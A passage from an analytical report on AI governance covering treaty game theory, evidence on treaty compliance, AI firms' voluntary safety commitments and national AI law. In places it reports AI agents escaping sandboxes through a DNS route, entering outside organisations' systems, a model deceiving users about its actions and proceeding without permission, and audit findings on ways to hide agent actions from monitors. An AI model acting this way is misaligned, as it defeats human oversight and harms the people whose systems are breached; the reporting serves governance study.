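Some writers on AI doubt that cheating would be tempting at all. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a treaty on superintelligence would probably not need the threat of airstrikes on rogue data centres, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, supported in *Time* in 2023. It describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers joint restraint to getting ahead, because winning could mean a war or losing control of the system. If so, T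 would be smaller than R in the formula, and countries would do better to comply even if nobody could detect cheating.

A government in a trust dilemma still races if it expects its rival to race, so it needs reassurance that the rival will hold back. To hold back itself, it must also believe that winning is dangerous. The US government's rejection of global rules suggests that it currently sees more to gain from being ahead.

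*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) looks for agreements that keep the temptation to cheat small. In its model, two blocs race at the risk of a catastrophe that would harm both. The most stable agreement is the one that gives the first country to cheat the smallest increase in its chance of winning. In the formula, negotiators would lower T instead of raising q. But the most stable agreement may not do the most to prevent a catastrophe.

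The most detailed of these models, in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), deals with the problem of a decisive lead by examining a pause in frontier development by a leading country and one six months behind. In its example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%. An inspection system that took 31 months on average to find a violation would be good enough at the start, because the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader.

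That margin shrinks because Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a cheat could move faster every month. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year and to 5.7 after two years. Inspectors then have to work faster, which costs more, and a government will pay for monitoring only while the pause is worth more to it than the monitoring costs. In the example, voluntary cooperation stops being possible after 18.9 months. Cooperation could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but would never start if it cost twice as much.

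Gan uses the model to test a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040. A five-year pause would exceed all of these limits. He suggests that cheaper monitoring, faster responses and a commitment by both countries to the same safety research would help. Limiting new chips during the pause would address the problem more directly, because growing compute closes the window.

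The dates depend on invented payoffs, and Gan calls his calibration illustrative. The direction of the result is more credible than the figures because it requires only that a cheating government's progress gets faster as its computing power grows. At his threshold, inspectors have a 32% chance of catching cheating in time, so a government that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of succeeding. Even when cooperation is possible, both countries racing remains an equilibrium in his model, so neither would have a reason to stop unless it expected the other to stop too.

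### What past treaties achieved

The largest statistical review of treaties gives much less reason for optimism than the first examples in game theory textbooks. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) collected 224 quantitative studies and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security had no measurable effect on average.

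*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports some odd results. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a trade treaty, was associated with one of the largest falls in child labour, while the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with a rise. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

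The study also compared ways of holding treaty members to account. Outside trade and finance, enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion was the only design choice that seemed likely to make treaties work better. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no measurable difference.

This weakens the case for the AI proposals that governments accept most easily, since most of them rely on reporting and discussion. But the categories are rough. The review's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming" as enforcement, alongside fines and legal penalties. The Financial Action Task Force's lists work by publicity, and governments changed their laws because they feared that banks would react to a listing. Publishing a breach may therefore achieve little unless someone with money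 or power responds to it.

Transparency can also be useful apart from its effect on behavior. A 72-hour notice would have let Australia close the hole in the Medicare site weeks earlier, even if it had not made OpenAI more careful.

Poirier and Hoffman found signs that treaties negotiated in larger forums had weaker effects, perhaps because negotiators dilute the text until everyone can accept it. Treaties from economic organisations such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) had measurable effects, but those from UN agencies did not. These findings seem to favour a deal among a few AI powers over a global one. But small groups may form when governments already agree, in which case negotiating in a smaller forum would not itself make a treaty more effective. Most statistical work on treaties has some version of this problem.

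### Whether treaties change states or attract willing ones

States choose which treaties to write and join, and they tend to choose ones they expect to keep. A high rate of compliance may therefore show only that the treaty required little. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates this with a story about school orchestras. A school board member cuts rehearsals by 75%, and the orchestras switch to easier music. She counts the wrong notes at concerts, finds no more than in a district that kept its rehearsals, and wrongly concludes that rehearsals are useless.

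They argue that a treaty should be judged by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Several celebrated agreements look shallow by this measure. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed their nuclear weapons to increase by 50% to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals required by the Montreal Protocol came before countries ratified it.

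Deeper agreements need stronger punishment. In one model of a trade deal, two countries begin with tariffs of 100%. A threat to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to protect a 5% cut. Even a threat to end it permanently can't protect a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal as the cuts get larger.

Governments have chosen AI commitments that are easy to keep. Even if every signatory honours the voluntary New Delhi declaration, that will not show whether governments would honour a demanding one.

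Political scientists have tried to separate the effect of signing a treaty from the effect of already being willing to comply. The best-known attempt concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which a country promises not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that accepted the article were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), von Stein reanalyzed her data, which covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Much of the change came before countries signed, partly because the Fund encouraged them to remove restrictions first. In roughly the four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%.

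Countries choose whether to sign, so comparing signatories with other countries can confuse the treaty's effect with the differences that led some to sign. After adjusting for unmeasured differences such as political will, von Stein concluded that selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the apparent effect. Signing still reduced restrictions by about 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, but the effect almost vanished after that. She thinks the treaty worked mainly as a screen, which let committed governments show markets their commitment.

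Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government that has staked its reputation on a promise may try harder to keep it when conditions get worse. They also found a flaw in von Stein's method that could make its estimates wrong however much data she had, and showed that most of the gap between her results and the original ones came from how each study handled time. They then paired signatories with very similar non-signatories. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to have restrictions, with a plausible range of 4 to 43 points.

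Their criticism of the method is convincing, but pairing can match countries only on what researchers have measured. They used signs such as openness to foreign capital as a proxy for political will, and governments that match on those signs may still differ in their private intentions. The safest reading is that Article VIII had some effect of its own, which a simple comparison can exaggerate.

An AI treaty that screened its members would be useful even if it didn't change their behavior. If it admitted only countries that already made their companies report intrusions within 72 hours, Australia could tell which foreign developers were likely to warn it. But screening gives little protection when a government changes its mind. The United States signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI but, after a change of president, refused to sign the Paris summit statement.

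### Punishment or help

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states rarely break treaties on purpose. Officials spend years negotiating a text that suits their country, and afterwards following it is routine, while anyone who wants to break it has to persuade colleagues. Breaches usually result from unclear wording, governments' limited capacity to carry out their promises, and the time that social and economic changes take. Because sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and seldom used, Chayes and Chayes recommend that treaty members instead clarify the rules, settle disputes and help one another comply.

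This view, which political scientists call the management school, assumes that states generally keep their treaties. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove this. They ask, for instance, how to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against all the years in which it left Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia alone. They defend the assumption as more useful to people who want to improve treaties.

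The point about capacity applies well to AI. Many modern treaties bind governments but are meant to change what private companies do. A government that promises to cut pollution has to pass a law, write regulations, hire inspectors and then get power stations and drivers to change. An AI treaty would work the same way. The United States could pass a perfect 72-hour law and still depend on OpenAI to search its own records for signs of intrusions.

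Downs and colleagues, who belong to the enforcement school, reply that the management school has mostly studied agreements that were easy to comply with. Where states had a strong incentive to cheat, they often did. Under the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s, American aircraft carriers exceeded their weight limit and Japan broke the rules systematically. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those it knew about. Trade rules improved after governments made retaliation easier. Under GATT, a country accused of breaking the rules could block a ruling against it, but under the WTO, which replaced GATT, a ruling stands unless every member rejects it.

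The enforcement school also has trouble explaining the treaties at the end of the Cold War, which made deep cuts in missiles and conventional forces without strong penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the collapse of Soviet power had changed what Moscow wanted. They are probably right, but this means that deep cooperation sometimes depends more on a change of interests than on punishment. The management school has trouble explaining the Gothenburg Protocol, a 1999 agreement on air pollution. Its wording was clear and its members had enough time to comply, yet some missed their targets, and governments with more political capacity did no better than others.

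Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, where nobody was watching, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate tanks for ballast water, which an inspector can see in port. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. The management school attributes this to the easier checks. Downs and colleagues point out that a port could also detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its owner about $20,000 a day.

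The tanker rules worked because inspectors could easily check compliance and foreign ports could penalize violations. A ban on AI agents breaking into computers resembles the old discharge limits, since outsiders see little of what happens during a test. A rule that companies must test agents on machines with no route to the internet is closer to the ballast tank requirement, because an inspector could check the equipment beforehand. But tankers have to visit foreign ports, whereas an AI company can test an agent without needing anything from another country. Foreign governments could penalize the company only when it wanted to sell them something.

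In the Medicare case, an agreed reporting channel and a clear definition of "discovery" could have removed some of the delay. Outsiders can't tell whether help or pressure would have made OpenAI write sooner. If the company needed a month to check the facts, it needed clearer rules and perhaps more staff, but if it was also in no hurry to publicise another break-in, it needed a deadline with a fine attached. A sensible rule would therefore offer a short extension to a company that promptly reported what it knew and penalise one that stayed silent.

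### What averages can tell governments about AI

Past treaties are a useful starting point for judging a new proposal. Treaties that require annual reports but impose no consequences have had almost no effect on average, so supporters of a similar AI treaty should explain why it would do better. The averages are much weaker evidence about what would happen if negotiators added penalties, because states may write penalties into treaties they already intend to keep, as they may have done in the WTO. Adding penalties to an AI treaty that the United States disliked might just keep it from joining.

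The review by Hoffman and colleagues also covers only treaties among more than two countries, so it leaves out the arms agreements between Washington and Moscow, the nearest precedents for a deal between the United States and China.

AI doesn't clearly belong to any one of the review's categories. An agreement to pause frontier development resembles a security treaty. One that gives companies access to foreign markets if they meet a safety standard is more like a trade treaty, because a country can punish a breach by withdrawing that access. Negotiators may be able to choose between these designs, but the second will repeat the better record of trade treaties only if market access is worth more to a government than what it gains by cheating.

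For some security treaties, the lack of a measurable effect may reflect the limits of the data more than a failure of the treaty. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have not studied many treaties rigorously enough. A treaty meant to prevent a rare disaster could also succeed for decades with too few events to measure its effect, and AI treaties would have the same problem. If a new rule required companies to report intrusions, the number of reports might even rise because companies would disclose more of them.

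An average also mixes demanding rules with easy ones. If the two governments in the earlier example (R = 3, P = 1, d = 0.8) had agreed only to make their companies report intrusions, hiding one might spare a government some embarrassment but would hardly change the balance of power. With T at 3.2 to reflect that small gain, a 2.5% chance of detection would be enough to make reporting worthwhile. A pause would require a far higher chance. Still, Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion only from OpenAI, and might not have had even a 2.5% chance of detecting it.

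## Whether AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

The evidence on treaties concerns promises between governments. Since 2023, AI companies have also made promises to the White House, at summits and in their own policies. These promises have no legal force, but they apply directly to the organisations that run the agents, and researchers can check whether the companies kept them.

### What the companies promised

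In July 2023 seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, including IBM and Nvidia, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities with outside help, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and reward people who report flaws. The other commitments covered labelling AI-generated sound and images, reporting on what models can and cannot do, studying harm to society, and using AI on problems such as climate change and cancer. The companies meant to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues, but set almost no deadlines.

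The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) were easier to check. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, explaining how it would measure severe risks and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. The sixteen original signatories included Zhipu AI from China and firms from Europe, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

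Some companies could use existing documents to keep the promise to publish. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, months before the Seoul summit. When OpenAI (2025) reported its progress ahead of the Paris summit, it cited its 2023 framework. Downs and colleagues warned about this kind of shallow commitment. The deadline probably had more effect on Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which published their first frameworks in early February 2025.

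The frameworks share many elements, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. These include conditions for halting development, plans for internal and external oversight, and procedures for updating the policy. The update procedures allow a company to change its commitments without violating them.

Outside testing of AI models started badly, but access later improved. Four developers had agreed at the Bletchley summit to let a British government institute test their models before release, but three had still not done so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation got early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. After the product's release, the center's staff found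 two flaws in it. When they combined these with a technique for hijacking agents, about half of their attempts to take control of the computer systems the agent was using succeeded, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

### Scoring the White House commitments

The most thorough audit is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

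The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the highest score was 67%. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores, because the average would have been 21% even if the other five companies had all scored 67%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps market them.

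The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Von Stein similarly found that countries that signed the monetary treaty had often already changed their practices.

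A low score may only mean that a company disclosed little. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything, and a company that protects its model weights well has good reason not to describe its security measures. Scores can also overstate how well a company has kept its commitments. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no such models passed automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

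OpenAI scored highest, but eighteen months after the cut-off its agents were breaking into other people's computers. None of the 30 indicators covered whether a company could keep its test agents off the internet. Companies promised to share information with governments without specifying which governments or how soon, so OpenAI could take a month to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion without clearly breaking its promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has met them, and that companies report publicly on each promise, for example after six months.

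### What outsiders found inside OpenAI

Auditors with access to a company can learn much more. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each placed one researcher at OpenAI to test the system that monitors its internal agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. They worked on OpenAI's devices and always had an escort, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

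METR's researchers found a method that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, and a possible way for coding agents to act with their user's full permissions. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* also reports that two settings could have switched off monitoring for new agents. The researchers estimated that only 75% to 94% of the agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its monitoring had gaps, but outsiders could not have worked out their size from its public documents.

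OpenAI still controlled what the public learned. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The evaluators expect future reviews to be more open, but a company that dislikes the terms can refuse to host one.

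### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the most demanding promise, and made it alone. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces the policy's history. The commitment led Anthropic to build better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it switched on a stricter set of safeguards. These measures were within the company's means. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause.

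Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they were safe, but passing did not show that they were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial it had supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished. Governments had done less than the company had hoped. Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, an American research institute, had concluded that nobody could yet protect model weights against the most capable states, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

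The company was blunter about competition when it spoke to the press. It told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member defended the new policy as more flexible than tying the company to the mast, an odd comparison because Ulysses had himself tied to the mast knowing he would want to get free.

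PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* argued that a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, and that Anthropic dropped its promise before having to act on it. In Anthropic's defence, it could have kept the wording and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but it said it had rejected this option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Its reasoning also matches the repeated game between rivals, in which restraint benefits one side only if the other holds back too. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI's framework had already, since April 2025, let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that overall risk did not rise.

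Anthropic replaced the pause with public goals that it grades itself on, which it called "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It also promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In certain circumstances, outside experts must review these reports with little or nothing redacted, although the company said in February that this requirement did not yet apply to its models. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times, according to the version history on its website.

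Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, promising not to develop a model whose risks it could not contain. One can fairly ask whether the new policy is consistent with that promise, but nobody has the authority to decide.

### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. The company cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own framework. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

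Anthropic responded that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). This confidence looks misplaced, because Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

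The second pause followed a smaller escape. On 20 September an OpenAI agent was trying to identify the writer of a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found that the system for looking up internet addresses could still reach the outside world. It used this connection to ask a public chatbot for the capital of France as a test, then sent 18 more questions. A human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff took about two and a half hours to stop it by hand. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further.

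That took 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The company's head of safety systems explained the decision in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, which thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Customers would have disliked both faults, so OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to hold it back. Its predecessor was less than a month old, which made the delay easier to accept.

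### Whether the promises made the difference

The cases differ in how much enforcement stood behind them.

| Case | Was the rule precise? | Who could detect a breach? | Who judged it? | What did a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Mostly not | Researchers, from what companies published | Nobody official | A poor score in an audit |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes on publishing a framework, no on acceptable risk | Anyone could see a missing framework, but only the company could measure most risks | Nobody | Bad publicity |
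| Anthropic's promise to pause | Less than Anthropic expected | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic | Criticism when it withdrew the promise |
| OpenAI's pauses | Partly, since its framework had a threshold for hacking ability | OpenAI's own monitors | OpenAI | Delays that OpenAI imposed on itself |
| METR and Redwood's review | There was no public standard to pass | Two outside researchers, for three weeks | The evaluators reported, but OpenAI decided what to fix | Publication of a summary |

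Supporters of voluntary commitments can point to results. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to its own within months, and that these ideas later informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. Government testers found flaws that the companies had missed. No regulator had ordered the pauses in August and September, which delayed valuable work.

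But the promises had the least effect where companies had the most to lose by keeping them. The August pause is the best evidence that a written policy can restrain a company, because OpenAI paused before Astra was known to have harmed anyone, partly on the basis of a threshold it had set in advance. Still, the Hugging Face break-in had just embarrassed the company, and it might have paused without any framework. It also decided for itself when to resume. If it had kept training and said nothing, no outsider could have demanded its records or made it stop.

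Another weakness was that most of the early promises concerned models that companies were about to release, whereas the agents that broke into Medicare and Hugging Face were internal. Altman now accepts this criticism, saying in September that the older frameworks had focused mainly on releasing finished models and that the industry had to pay more attention to development, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough, before training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable.

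### Whether rivals can bind themselves

The White House obtained a new set of promises on 29 September 2026, while OpenAI's second pause was still in force. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord that fills some of the gaps in the 2023 commitments. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, under the accord, companies should monitor their models during training and make sure the models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check these controls, an independent auditor should check them again, and a board committee should see that the company fixes any problems.

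The accord therefore provides for detection but leaves judgment largely to the company's own board. It creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). None of its four layers of control requires a company to warn a government whose website an agent has entered, so in another case like Australia's, a warning would still depend on the company's goodwill.

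Two months later, OpenAI proposed that developers also agree on how capable their models may become. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November by Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards, starting with evidence that people could monitor the model. Altman and Brockman said the September pause had come at "a real competitive cost", and that OpenAI was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise, but OpenAI drew a different conclusion.

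As the main yardstick they suggested perplexity, following an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A token is a word or part of a word. Suppose a model reads N tokens and gives the i-th one, before seeing it, a probability of p(i). Its average loss L and its perplexity are

L = −(1/N) · [ln p(1) + ln p(2) + … + ln p(N)]

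perplexity = e^L.

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. A better model gives the right tokens higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower. A limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity for each company's models until that company met the conditions.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the losses of his own company's models. He welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that the measure would not work as a limit, because reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable while leaving this loss unchanged. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four older OpenAI models, with their scores on an index of general capability:

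| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the figure, and that limiting only this stage of training would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to misbehave. The agent that escaped on 20 September was in reward-based training at the time.

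He also said in his reply that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A licensing rule that started at that level would have missed them. A METR researcher quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thinks perplexity is a better guide than compute because much of the recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. But according to the same post, differences in training data and in how models split up text make the scores hard to compare between companies.

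Kaplan would rather combine several checks. He suggested testing finished models, including their ability to evade monitoring, and tracking how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. These checks would be harder to game than one number but would require more judgment, and the companies would have to agree on whose judgment to accept. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that Pachocki's original proposal also did not specify who would verify compliance.

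So far the two rivals have exchanged information that each would once have kept secret, but neither has accepted a limit. Both also have an interest in which measure the industry picks, because a limit would slow down whichever company reached it first. They and Google plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, where they could agree on a measure. The body would not by itself bind Meta, xAI or any developer in China. Altman has said that companies should start without waiting for new laws, but that international coordination is the clearest case where OpenAI would need governments to help.

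## National law, chip export controls and the US–China channel

Some governments can already make AI companies follow rules without a treaty. The European Union can fine companies that sell AI to Europeans, California can sue developers based there, and the United States can keep the best chips from foreign buyers. The United States and China have also agreed to tell each other about serious AI incidents, but neither has set a penalty for failing to do so.

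### Access to the European market

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2025, such companies have had to document their models, publish a summary of their training data and adopt a policy for respecting copyright. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the company must also test it, reduce its risks, secure its weights and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office. Any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is normally treated as posing systemic risk.

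Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, "without undue delay" means a first report within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days if there has been a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. The code is soft law, but following it is an accepted way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. A company that signed the code and then ignored it would have trouble convincing the Commission that it had met its binding duties some other way.

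The European Commission can demand a company's documents, test its model and tell the company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, but its home government cannot veto it.

The power to fine these developers began only on 2 August 2026, weeks after OpenAI's agents had entered the Medicare site and Hugging Face. EU amendments adopted in 2026 postponed most duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027, but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. Companies have until August 2027 to bring into compliance any models that were on sale before August 2025. Contested EU cases against technology companies often take years, so the fining power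 has had little chance to be tested.

An earlier start would probably not have helped Australia. The Act's duties on general-purpose models mainly concern models on the European market, and generally don't cover purely internal use that is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights. The Act also excludes most research before release and systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If the internal agent in the Medicare case ran on a model that OpenAI was already selling in Europe, the Commission might have had a case, but OpenAI would have had to report to the AI Office, not to the Australian government.

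European data protection law already requires the organisation responsible for the data to report a breach within 72 hours. In a European version of the Medicare case, the health agency might have had to report the intrusion, but the company whose agent broke in would not have.

The EU AI Act exempts developers of openly shared models from some paperwork, but not from its duties on systemic risk. Even so, the Commission could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. A company can also avoid the Act by keeping its models out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld some new image-handling models from European users and blamed unpredictable regulation. The threat of a fine works only while European customers are worth more to a company than the cost of complying.

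### The law where developers work

California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so it can regulate what they do in their laboratories as well as what they sell. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives legal force to the kind of framework that companies promised voluntarily in Seoul. A company can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish and explain the change.

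Unlike the European rules, the statute clearly covers internal use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models used inside the company. The statute also bars retaliation against employees who report such dangers. This could help with detection, since outsiders may have no other way to learn that a company is hiding something.

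Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But few incidents qualify. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception also counts if a model uses it to evade its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare intrusion injured nobody, so OpenAI probably did not have to tell California about it, let alone Australia. New York's RAISE Act is due to introduce a 72-hour reporting deadline in January 2027, but those reports will also go to a state government.

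California's duties apply only to companies that have trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan noted that most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach that level. A company with one model above the threshold must publish a framework, but it can release models below the threshold without the safety report that the statute requires for those above it.

California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, filed in November 2026, could matter more than these penalties. In a civil case, the state can seek internal records and question employees under oath, which the UN's scientific panel has no power to do. OpenAI has to obey the court's orders or appeal them. But the suit may take years, and a settlement could end it without any public finding. Australia would benefit only indirectly, for example if the court ruled on how carefully a developer must contain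 its agents.

The federal government may limit states' power to regulate AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his administration has asked Congress to override many of them. Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a federal testing programme and fine violators at least $1 million a day. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman who wants a pause in advanced AI development, says that action "can't wait until 2027", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

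China mainly regulates what companies offer to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launching a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Regulators can suspend such services and block foreign ones. The rules do not apply to companies that develop or use AI without offering it to the public in China, so they would not cover an internal agent, and the European rules might not either. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have also had to report major cyber incidents within an hour, but this duty again falls on the organisation whose network is affected. The Chinese government put a general AI law on its legislative plan in 2023 but has not yet passed one.

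### Controls on chips

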